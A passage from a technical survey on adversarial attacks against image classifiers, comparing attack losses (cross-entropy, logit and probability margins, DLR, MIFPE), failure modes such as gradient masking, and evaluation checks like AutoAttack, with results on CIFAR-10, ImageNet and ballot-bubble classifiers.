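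A model can also weaken cross-entropy by keeping its logits close together. The clearest case is GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), a defence from 2021 that trains on adversarial examples and gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked it with ordinary PGD after multiplying the logits by 10. They did the same to two other defences. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 steps:

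| Defence | As its developers reported | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |

GAIRAT had appeared the most robust of the three by seven points, but it is the least robust when each defence is judged by the better attack against it. The first column's figures come from the defences' original papers, so other details of the attacks may account for part of the change. But Hitaj and colleagues also tried factors from 0.01 to 100, and the attack was strongest at 10 for GAIRAT and at 1 for the other two.

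They argue that multiplication restores a vanished gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment with the saturated model. But Croce and Hein divided the logits in that experiment. Multiplying them makes saturation worse, which would explain why the attack became weaker on the other two defences. At ten times the scale, any margin above 1.66 makes the correct label's term round to zero.

Multiplying GAIRAT's logits may have strengthened the attack because the logits were too close together. The cross-entropy gradient would then have been spread over all nine wrong classes, and the larger scale would have concentrated it on the highest-scoring one. Taking more steps does not correct this problem. Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy, which had made the defence look sound.

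No single scaling factor for the logits would have suited all three defences. MIFPE sets the factor separately for each image at each step, dividing the logits when the largest two differ by more than 1 and multiplying them when the difference is smaller. The margin loss needs no such factor, although Hitaj and colleagues did not try it on GAIRAT.

### How well do probability margins work in practice?

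Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin on 29 of the highest-ranked models on the RobustBench leaderboard. They ran 100 steps of PGD with each of four losses, under l∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The probability margin was the strongest of the four losses on every model. The table gives the median reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from each change of loss.

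| Dataset | Classes | Models | Cross-entropy to logit margin | Logit margin to probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 11 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The logit margin was a stronger attack loss than cross-entropy on 26 of the 29 models. Its advantage nearly disappeared on ImageNet, where cross-entropy was stronger on three models. One clear exception there was a model with a robust accuracy of 67.55% under cross-entropy and 59.79% under the logit margin.

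The gain from the probability margin was largest on ImageNet, which suggests that using every logit matters more when there are more classes. However, the ImageNet models also differ in design and the budget is smaller, so the number of classes may not explain the larger gain.

These results may differ from the 44% success rate of f2 because PGD needs no constant c and adversarial training makes a model's softmax less likely to saturate. The probability margin is still a poor choice for a model with very large logits, as the linear example shows.

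In the same experiments with plain PGD, MIFPE was a stronger loss than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, lowering robust accuracy by a further 0.3 to 0.8 points. The exception was the ImageNet model just mentioned, where robust accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin. Xie and colleagues beat MIFPE only by using the probability margin in a two-stage attack, which first works on one half of the loss and then on the whole. An existing attack uses the same two stages with the logit margin, which allows a direct comparison. The probability version was stronger on all 29 models, but by a median of only 0.09 points and at most 0.55.

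The staged attack by Liu and colleagues also uses probabilities. Its first stage lowers p_y. Under an l∞ budget, this stage takes the same steps as cross-entropy, because the gradient of −p_y is p_y times that of cross-entropy. Later stages raise the probability margin divided by the gap between the largest wrong probability and the second-, third-, fourth- or fifth-largest probability overall. This ratio resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits.

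Liu and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 steps and reported error rates, converted here to robust accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50.85% under PGD with cross-entropy, 47.38% under their C&W attack, 47.14% under Auto-PGD with DLR and 46.70% under the new attack. On a model trained with MART, another form of adversarial training, the figures were 54.09%, 51.84%, 49.64% and 47.65%, in the same order.

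The new attack changes the schedule as well as the loss, so these gains don't show that using probabilities alone makes an attack stronger. Liu and colleagues also report an average lead of 3.77 points over C&W, which probably overstates the difference. Under their l2 budget, C&W was 7 points weaker than cross-entropy on the TRADES model and nearly 11 points weaker on the MART model. The gap between the two losses was always smaller in the l2 comparisons by Croce and Hein and by Yu and colleagues, so the settings of the C&W attack may explain its weak results.

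A good loss can bring a single short attack close to the best known result. On WRN-70-16, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy to 65.95% in 100 steps, while AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, took at least 4,900 steps to reduce it to 65.87%. But on the MMA-trained model, T-MIFPE left accuracy at 47.05% and AutoAttack at 39.76%, a gap several times larger than any difference between the losses on that model.

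## Why can the attack stall when its gradients are sound?

An attacker can compute every gradient accurately and still end with an image that the model classifies correctly. A gradient gives the small change to the current image that raises the loss fastest, but following it can lead away from the nearest adversarial example. Several of these failures come from how the margin loss combines the logits.

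### The highest wrong logit may not belong to the closest class

Suppose the correct class is A and the attacker has an l∞ budget of 0.3. For a linear classifier, the distance to a boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the size of the gap's gradient:

| Wrong class | Logit gap to A | Size of the gradient | l∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

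These are the values at the input (0, 0) for a classifier with the logits

z_A = 0, z_B = x_1 + x_2 − 1, z_C = −5x_1 − 5x_2 − 2

The attacker can only change the prediction to C, but B has the larger logit, so the margin loss compares A with B and its gradient is (1, 1). The attacker raises both values and ends at (0.3, 0.3), where B's logit is still 0.4 below A's. Every step also lowers C's logit, so C never replaces B in the loss. An attack that targets C moves to (−0.3, −0.3), where C's logit is 1 above A's.

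Cross-entropy leads to C in this case, because C's gradient is five times as large as B's, while B's probability is only 2.7 times as large as C's. Doubling every logit raises the ratio of the probabilities to about 7, and cross-entropy then leads to B as well.

With two input values, C is already the rival at about 26% of random starts, so five restarts would succeed 78% of the time. Restarts are far less likely to succeed on an image, which has many more input values. If the same gradients are spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, the random changes nearly cancel out, and C overtakes B only if the average change is below −0.083, more than 26 standard deviations from zero.

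DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015), compares the wrong classes by distance instead of by logit. The attacker computes the ratio in the last column of the table for every wrong class and moves towards the class with the smallest ratio, here C. On a linear classifier, this gives the smallest change that alters the label. On a deep network, the attacker moves to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the ratios there and repeats until the label changes. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, DeepFool needed slightly smaller changes than the older L-BFGS attack and ran more than 30 times faster. But the ratios are accurate only if the gradients stay the same all the way to the boundary. On a neural network, DeepFool is therefore a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, as *A Survey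 of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out.

### Trying every class in turn

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack avoids having to guess the right rival class by targeting a different wrong class t at each restart, using the two-label loss z_t − z_y. On a linear classifier with K classes, the starting point of each search doesn't matter, so K − 1 searches, one for each wrong class, are certain to find an adversarial example if one exists within the budget.

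In a test on a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes, ordinary PGD with the margin loss and two random starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed. MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the rate for ordinary PGD fell to 92.39%. This failure matters most for robust models, which leave few classes within reach and are the ones evaluators most want to measure.

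On trained networks, Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps, 180,000 per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million for MNIST. These are the robust accuracies:

| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted gained only a little over ordinary PGD, but with a single start per class it still did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. On MNIST, ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts did better. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear near its inputs, so a search aimed at the right target class can still get stuck, and many starts help more than many targets.

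The choice of attack also changed a comparison between two ImageNet models, one of which had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features. The denoising model looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Running a separate search for each wrong class takes 9 searches for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues reduce this number by trying only the classes with the highest logits at the original input. Two classes were enough to beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models they tested. But this shortcut can leave out a class with a low logit and a steep gradient, which partly restores the original problem.

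Later attacks kept the idea. One of AutoAttack's component attacks is targeted DLR, which *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes as the strongest of them.

### When one logit's gradient outweighs the other

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of ∇z_r, which raises the rival's logit, and −∇z_y, which lowers the correct class's logit. When the two terms have opposite signs at a pixel, the one with the larger magnitude determines the direction of the step. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates in this way and takes the attack in a poor direction.

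On a linear classifier, the sum is the right direction however unequal its terms are. The trouble comes when the larger term soon runs out. Suppose an attacker starts at (0, 0) with an l∞ budget of 1, and the rival's logit is

z_r = x_2 − 2x_1

The correct class's logit is 2 − 5x_1 when x_1 is between −0.1 and 0.1. Outside that range it is constant, at 2.5 below −0.1 and 1.5 above 0.1.

At the start, ∇z_r is (−2, 1) and −∇z_y is (5, 0), so the margin loss's gradient is (3, 1) and the attacker raises both x_1 and x_2. Once x_1 passes 0.1, the correct logit stops falling and the gradient becomes (−2, 1), which pushes x_1 back down. The attack settles at (0.1, 1), where the correct logit is 1.5 and the rival's is 0.8, so the label stays correct. An attacker who raises z_r alone reaches (−1, 1) instead, where the correct logit rises to 2.5 but the rival's reaches 3, so the label is wrong.

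Ma and colleagues turn this into an attack called margin decomposition. The first 20 of its 100 steps use only one of the two terms, alternating between them from one restart to the next. The remaining 80 use the whole margin loss. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to zero.

The gradient imbalance ratio is a way to diagnose this problem. The evaluator takes the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and splits them into two groups by which term is larger. They then add up the absolute entries of the margin gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller, so totals of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 4. A high ratio is a sign that the attack may be weak, but it is a poor guide to the model's true robustness. MART, for example, has a higher ratio than two defences that turned out to be 11 and 34 points less robust.

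A more direct test is to run PGD with each term alone. On an ordinary adversarially trained model, each term was a weaker loss than the full margin, as expected with half the information. On four other defences, raising z_r alone worked better than using the full margin. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for those four defences and TRADES. In the last two columns, the attacker tries every target class.

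| Defence | Margin loss | Margin decomposition | DLR, all targets | Margin decomposition, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.07 | 52.74 | 52.53 | 52.51 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12 | 45.07 | 37.53 | 37.54 |
| Feature scattering | 69.56 | 42.16 | 37.29 | 36.72 |
| Bilateral training | 61.50 | 39.39 | 38.55 | 37.03 |
| Sensible training | 60.68 | 39.91 | 35.94 | 34.87 |

Margin decomposition was the strongest untargeted attack on all 17 defences in the comparison. It beat the next best attack by more than 2 points on six defences and by 0.5 to 2 points on the rest. Most of this advantage disappears when the attacker tries every class as a target, which takes about ten times as many steps. On 13 of the 17 defences, the all-target versions of margin decomposition and DLR were within 0.06 points of each other.

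Targeting every class does not by itself keep the attack from stalling. MultiTargeted, with small fixed steps, left robust accuracy at 66.30% on adversarial interpolation and 57.51% on bilateral training. Targeting the same classes with the DLR loss left it 29 and 19 points lower, probably because that attack used Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps.

Large early steps may also explain part of margin decomposition's success, since Ma and colleagues found that it works better with them. Their experiment with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the loss at nearby points, better isolates the effect of the loss. They ran SPSA with and without the two-stage loss, using the same number of steps. The two-stage loss raised the success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible training.

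One cause of imbalance is label smoothing, which trains a model on labels that give every wrong class an equal share of the probability. This evens out the wrong logits and shrinks their gradients, so −∇z_y dominates. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
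| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

An evaluator who relied on PGD would have concluded that label smoothing improved the adversarially trained model by almost six points, when it made no real difference.

Xie and colleagues later built their two-stage probability attack on the same design but gained little more. Ma and colleagues put margin decomposition into an ensemble modelled on AutoAttack, and it was at most 0.4 points stronger than AutoAttack on any model. Margin decomposition is therefore most useful to an evaluator who wants an attack that takes little compute, or who suspects that a defence has flattened the wrong logits.

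### Flat stretches and ridges

Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss becomes constant once the target's lead reaches κ, so their search can then concentrate on shrinking the perturbation. PGD has no other term to move the image, so it stops. With κ = 0, it can stop so close to the boundary that rounding the pixels may reverse the misclassification. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, saw rounding spoil adversarial examples from attacks such as PGD. They therefore check a rounded copy of the image at every step and count a success only if the model gives that copy the target label. An attacker can also avoid the problem by removing the loss's lower limit or raising κ.

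The maximum over the other classes causes a separate difficulty, because the gradient changes abruptly wherever two of them tie for the highest score. In an untargeted attack on a linear classifier, the objective being maximized rises on both sides of the tie, so the attacker moves further into whichever side it starts on, which may be the wrong one, as in the example with B and C. In a targeted attack, the objective falls on both sides, and the attacker can step back and forth across the tie without increasing it.

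Suppose two classes, P and Q, both lead the target by 0.2 at (0, 0), and the l∞ budget is 0.3. Their leads are

P: 0.2 − 2x_1 + x_2

Q: 0.2 − 2x_2 + x_1

A sign step of 0.1 against P reaches (0.1, −0.1). P is now 0.1 behind the target, but Q's lead has grown to 0.5. The next step, against Q, returns to (0, 0), and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps only make the cycle smaller. The attack therefore never reaches (0.3, 0.3), where the target is 0.1 ahead of both P and Q. The sign function is partly responsible. Under an l2 budget, the two steps would follow the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which add up to (1, 1), so each pair of steps would make progress.

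Lin and colleagues observed the same pattern on a CIFAR-10 image, where two classes took turns having the highest probability for 40 steps and the target never overtook both. They also found that, at one or more of the budgets they tried, the label returned to the same wrong class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images on an MMA-trained model and for 265 of 512 on a second defence. The pattern is therefore common, but these counts include attacks that eventually succeeded, so they don't show how many failures it causes.

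Their remedy is to add up the leads of all the classes that are ahead of the target, and lower the sum:

sum of max(z_i − z_t, 0), over all classes i other than t

They add a tiny constant inside the maximum so that ties count. In the example, the sum is 0.4 − x_1 − x_2 while both classes lead, so the attacker raises both values at once. With this loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with other losses, depending on the dataset and the model. Their full attack, which also uses the sizes of the gradient's entries and replaces the projection with a penalty for leaving the budget, found a further 0.3% to 1.3%.

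### Other ways out of a local optimum

Restarting a failed search from another random point often achieves little on robust models. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) compared a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD with DLR to five restarts of 200 steps each. The restarts used ten times the computation but lowered robust accuracy by half a point or less on 17 of their 19 CIFAR-10 models. Ma and colleagues tried 100 restarts of 400 steps on the four defences with imbalanced gradients. On three of them, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points but remained 16 to 26 points higher than under margin decomposition. Momentum made the attack weaker on the same three.

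Varying the model's outputs at the start works much better than varying the pixels. In output diversified initialisation, the attacker uses the first two steps to raise a randomly weighted sum of the logits, then switches to the usual loss. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, this attack reduced the robust accuracy of the four imbalanced defences to between 45% and 51%, compared with 61% to 73% under the margin loss. This fits the calculation for 3,072 pixels, in which random pixel changes cancel out and hardly affect the logits.

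Schwinn and colleagues' loss, Jitter, adds randomness at every step. It divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by 10 and applies the softmax. The attacker then adds random noise to the resulting probabilities and maximises their Euclidean distance from the ideal output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The noise changes how much each class contributes to the gradient, so a class with almost no probability can occasionally affect the direction of a step. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, so adding noise to the wrong classes' probabilities would not help an attacker who uses it.

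Jitter beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 models, with a median lead of about half a point over the best of the three. The largest lead, 13.8 points, came on a model trained with manifold regularisation, whose logits are very close together. Schwinn and colleagues added the parts of the loss one at a time on that model:

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
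| With rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| With Euclidean distance in place of cross-entropy | 18.13% |
| With noise | 7.54% |

Rescaling therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy, although the noise removed more than half of what remained. Noise also improved the attack by more than 3 points on the MMA-trained model. Schwinn and colleagues chose the noise level separately for each model, using 100 images, so part of Jitter's small lead on the other models may come from this tuning.

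An attacker can also change the loss partway through a run, since one loss may still rise at a point where another has stopped. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* tested PGD runs that switch between losses. Compared with using a single loss, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points. Both combinations were stronger than their component losses on every model tested. The staged attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 also changes its loss during the run.

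The last remedy, from Yu, Gao and Xu's *LAFEAT*, uses the network's inner layers. The attacker trains a small classifier on the features that an inner layer produces, while keeping the original network fixed. The attacker then follows the gradient of a loss that mixes the small classifier's logits with the network's own. The idea is that scrambling the inner features will usually disturb later layers too, even if the final logits give little guidance at first. The attacker tries several proportions for the mixture, and drops the small classifier's logits from the loss whenever they already give a wrong label. The attack succeeds only if the original network gives a wrong label.

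Yu, Gao and Xu combined this with MultiTargeted's search over classes and compared it with AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences. Their attack was stronger on all 20 and used at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. On 12 of the defences, the two attacks differed by 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points in the accuracy they left. The largest difference was 2.26 points, on a defence whose accuracy fell to 13.42% under AutoAttack and 11.16% under the new attack.

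Using the inner layers adds little to the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network. On one such model, 100 steps of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 47.06%. The new attack reduced it to 41.21% without the inner layer and 41.05% with it, so other parts of the attack accounted for nearly all of the gain. One of those parts is the logit rescaling that Yu and Xu later made the basis of MIFPE.

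## What if the gradient is masked before the logits, and how can one tell?

An attacker who uses the logits avoids only the masking that the softmax causes. The gradient still has to pass from the logits back to the pixels, and a fault in any earlier layer spoils the margin loss as much as cross-entropy. Suppose a defence transforms the input with a function g before the classifier processes it. The gradient of the margin loss is then

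∇L = Jᵀ (∇z_r − ∇z_y)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g's outputs with respect to the pixels, and the bracket holds gradients with respect to those outputs. If J is zero, random or wildly out of scale, so is ∇L. The gradient of every other loss on the logits contains the same factor.

### Three ways a defence can break the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts these faults into three kinds. It uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that follows from how a defence is built, not for masking that a network learns during training.

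Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some operation has no useful derivative. Suppose the linear classifier from the earlier sections first rounds each input value to the nearest 0.1. At (1, 0.5), a tiny change to either value disappears in the rounding, so the margin loss has a gradient of (0, 0) and PGD never moves. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the logits but treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (−2, 2), and a sign step of 0.3 leads to (0.7, 0.8), which the classifier labels B. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Any smooth function that approximates the operation can take the place of the identity. They found that also using the smooth function to compute the logits made the attack far weaker or useless.

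One defence that BPDA broke was thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' attack but 30% under BPDA. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, without the encoding, had 47%. The encoding had therefore made the model less robust, probably because its adversarial training used examples from the developers' weaker attack.

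Stochastic gradients come from defences that transform the input or the network at random. Each gradient is correct for one random draw, but the next draw may need a different step. In the linear example, suppose the randomness makes B the strongest rival in half the draws and C in the other half. The gradient of the margin loss is then either (−2, 2) or (−2, −1), so x_2 moves up and down. The average is (−2, 0.5), which raises x_2 steadily. The general remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many draws before each step. Success also needs a stricter definition, since a lucky draw can produce a wrong label. For two random defences, Athalye and colleagues also calculated a success rate that counted an image only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten, and the rate was still above 90%.

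Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying the input. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it ends up about 10^30 times too small, and if each step doubles it, about 10^30 times too large. The margin loss gives the gradient a weight of 1 at the logits, but the loop still multiplies that gradient. Since PGD uses only the gradient's signs, the damage comes from rounding to zero and from factors that differ between pixels. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the input as x = h(v) and adjusts v, with h chosen so that g(h(v)) = h(v), where g is the loop's computation.

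The table compares accuracy under the original evaluations with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues found. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, which also avoids differentiating through the loop.

| Defence | Fault | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
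| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two both used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

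### Defences that train the logits

Some defences act on the logits directly, so an attacker gains little by bypassing the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several in 2018. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between an image's logits and those of its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

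Most of the claimed gains disappeared under stronger attacks. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reported that a network trained with adversarial logit pairing had 0.6% accuracy under the threat model its developers had chosen. Mosbach and colleagues concluded the same year that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made adversarial examples harder to find without making the model more robust. They found that adversarial logit pairing did add some robustness, but much less than its developers had claimed. Croce and Hein cite the work by Mosbach and colleagues as evidence that PGD's results depend strongly on the step size.

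A network can lower a penalty on large logits by dividing them all by ten, without changing the predicted labels or the steps of PGD with the margin loss. The penalty can hinder that attack only by changing the shape of the logits as a function of the input, for example by flattening them around the training images. The attacker's gradients are then accurate but lead to poor local optima, as in the previous section. Larger steps and more restarts are more likely to help than switching to another loss.

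### What must happen when the budget has no limit

Evaluators can check for masked gradients by looking for results that a sound attack could not produce, since robust accuracy alone does not reveal masking. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy must fall to 0%. If it does not, the attack has failed. The step size in this test has to grow with the budget, since 100 steps of 2/255 cannot turn a black pixel white.

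Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) report a recent failure of this test in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled, using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy under an l∞ budget of 255/255, which permits any image. One model, a transformer called CaiT-C, still had a robust accuracy of 1.7% after extensive tuning. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they switched to a loss they call modified DLR, which removes the denominator from DLR and leaves the margin loss.

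Switching losses should have made no difference in exact arithmetic. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(L)), where L is the margin loss, so it rises whenever L rises and its gradient points the same way. Under an l∞ budget, Auto-PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and whether the loss has gone up, so both losses should lead to the same images. Rounding in the softmax is therefore the likely cause of the difference, unless the two attacks' settings also differed.

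Raising the budget must also never raise robust accuracy, because every change allowed before is still allowed. Similarly, an l1 budget of 1 or more allows any one-pixel change, because the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes and a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can change by at most 1. On another ballot classifier, VGG16-B, one of the one-pixel attacks by Kamal and colleagues succeeded on 22.6% of images. Their l1 attack succeeded on none with a budget of 4 and on 11.5% with a budget of 8. If both attacks kept to their limits, the l1 attack missed many adversarial examples, even though it used the margin loss and reduced accuracy to 0% at its largest budget. Passing the test with an unlimited budget is therefore weak evidence that an attack works well at small budgets.

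Failing the test also doesn't show how much a model's published figure overstates its robustness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, removed the budget from Auto-PGD attacks on six published robust models and tried ten images per model. Whether they used cross-entropy or DLR, the attacks failed on at least two images for every model. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the evaluations of these models are unreliable. But a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255.

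### What a change of attack can reveal

A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one, because a white-box attacker could always ignore the gradients and run the gradient-free attack. If it does, the gradients are misleading. Similarly, a single-step attack should not beat one with many steps, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Thermometer encoding failed a related check in its developers' paper, where adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

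The RobustBench leaderboard now flags a model when Square Attack, a gradient-free attack, finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss masked gradients, because gradient-free attacks need a lot of computation and may also fail.

Rescaling the logits or changing the attack's loss leaves every predicted label the same, so the true robust accuracy cannot change. A large change in the measured robust accuracy means at least one attack is missing adversarial examples. Pintor and colleagues compared losses on seven defences with known flaws in their evaluations, using 100 test images for each. The table shows robust accuracy for five of these defences, and the last column gives the result after Pintor and colleagues diagnosed and repaired the attack.

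| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The first row is the saturated softmax case again, but in the last two rows the logit-based loss fails instead. Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs. Far from the training data, its scores become nearly equal, which makes DLR's denominator tiny and the loss useless. Defences that reject inputs also change what counts as a successful attack. An attacker who raises the highest wrong logit may only raise the score of the rejection class, so the loss has to account for rejection.

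Comparing losses does not always reveal a masked gradient. In the row for input transformations, cross-entropy and DLR both give 12% instead of the correct 0%, because the same random gradients affect both losses. Rescaling the logits detects even less, since it can reveal problems in the softmax but not in the layers before it.

### Counting zeros and other checks on the search

An evaluator can also inspect the gradients directly. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a study of ballot classifiers, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) counted how often the gradient was zero. They had trained their models in the usual way, with no defence, and knew of no earlier case of gradient masking in undefended models. They tested each model on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly. For a ResNet-20 trained only on filled and blank bubbles, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero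 at the first PGD step on all 1,000 images. For a linear classifier trained on the same data, it was never zero.

A small convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles and for none of the blank ones, but the blank bubbles' gradients were also faulty. The wrong class's probability averaged about 10^−21 for the blank bubbles, so the margin must have been above 38 for every one of them. The correct label's term in the gradient rounds to zero at a margin of about 16.6, so these gradients were missing that term. Counting zero gradients does not detect this kind of partial loss.

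Counting the zero gradients again with the margin loss helps to show where they come from. If they disappear, the softmax caused them; otherwise, the cause comes before the logits. Mahmood and colleagues traced their zero gradients to the softmax and also switched to the difference between the two logits as the loss.

Pintor and colleagues turned zero gradients and the unlimited budget into automatic checks and added four more:

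- *Unstable loss.* The evaluator computes the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 of the image. An average change of 10% or more suggests random or very noisy gradients, which call for averaging. The measure suits cross-entropy better than the margin loss, since it divides by the starting loss and the margin loss is zero at the decision boundary.
- *Discarded successes.* Some programs return the last image of the search even if only an earlier one had a wrong label. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. It affected 33% of images in the original evaluation of input transformations.
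- *Unfinished search.* If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the loss's total improvement, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.
- *Wrong target.* An attacker sometimes replaces part of a defence with something easier to differentiate. If the resulting image fools the substitute but not the real model, the loss does not represent the defence well enough.

These checks detect only known failures, so a clean result does not rule out a stronger attack. They are most useful for choosing how to fix the attack. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer. To attack it, Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points, kept the best image and ran more steps. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, but two of the checks still gave warnings.

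### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built several of these comparisons into a standard set of attacks, called AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, with the same nine targets and number of steps.
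4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The first two attacks protect against a loss that fails on a particular model, and the fourth protects against useless gradients. Combining the attacks image by image helps because they can fail on different images. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy, combining them may leave anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it reduced robust accuracy to more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the strongest possible attack.

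The fixed design does not suit every model. Three of the four attacks need gradients, so against a defence with shattered gradients, the evaluation depends almost entirely on Square Attack. The targeted DLR formula uses the fourth-largest logit, so it cannot run on a two-class problem such as the ballots. Later versions of the program warn about randomness and zero gradients, but the evaluator still has to adapt the attack.

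### Does a penalty on the logits cure the fault or hide it?

ConjMask, a defence that Zhang, Lou and colleagues proposed in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), failed when the attack loss changed, and they responded by adding a penalty on the logits. They argue that accuracy and insensitivity to small changes limit each other, much as position and momentum do in quantum mechanics. ConjMask fine-tunes an ordinary classifier without adversarial examples. In training images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, it finds the pixels where the pixel value times the gradient is largest and partly replaces them with random values.

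They then added a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that encourages similar outputs for the masked image and a plain image of the same average brightness. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

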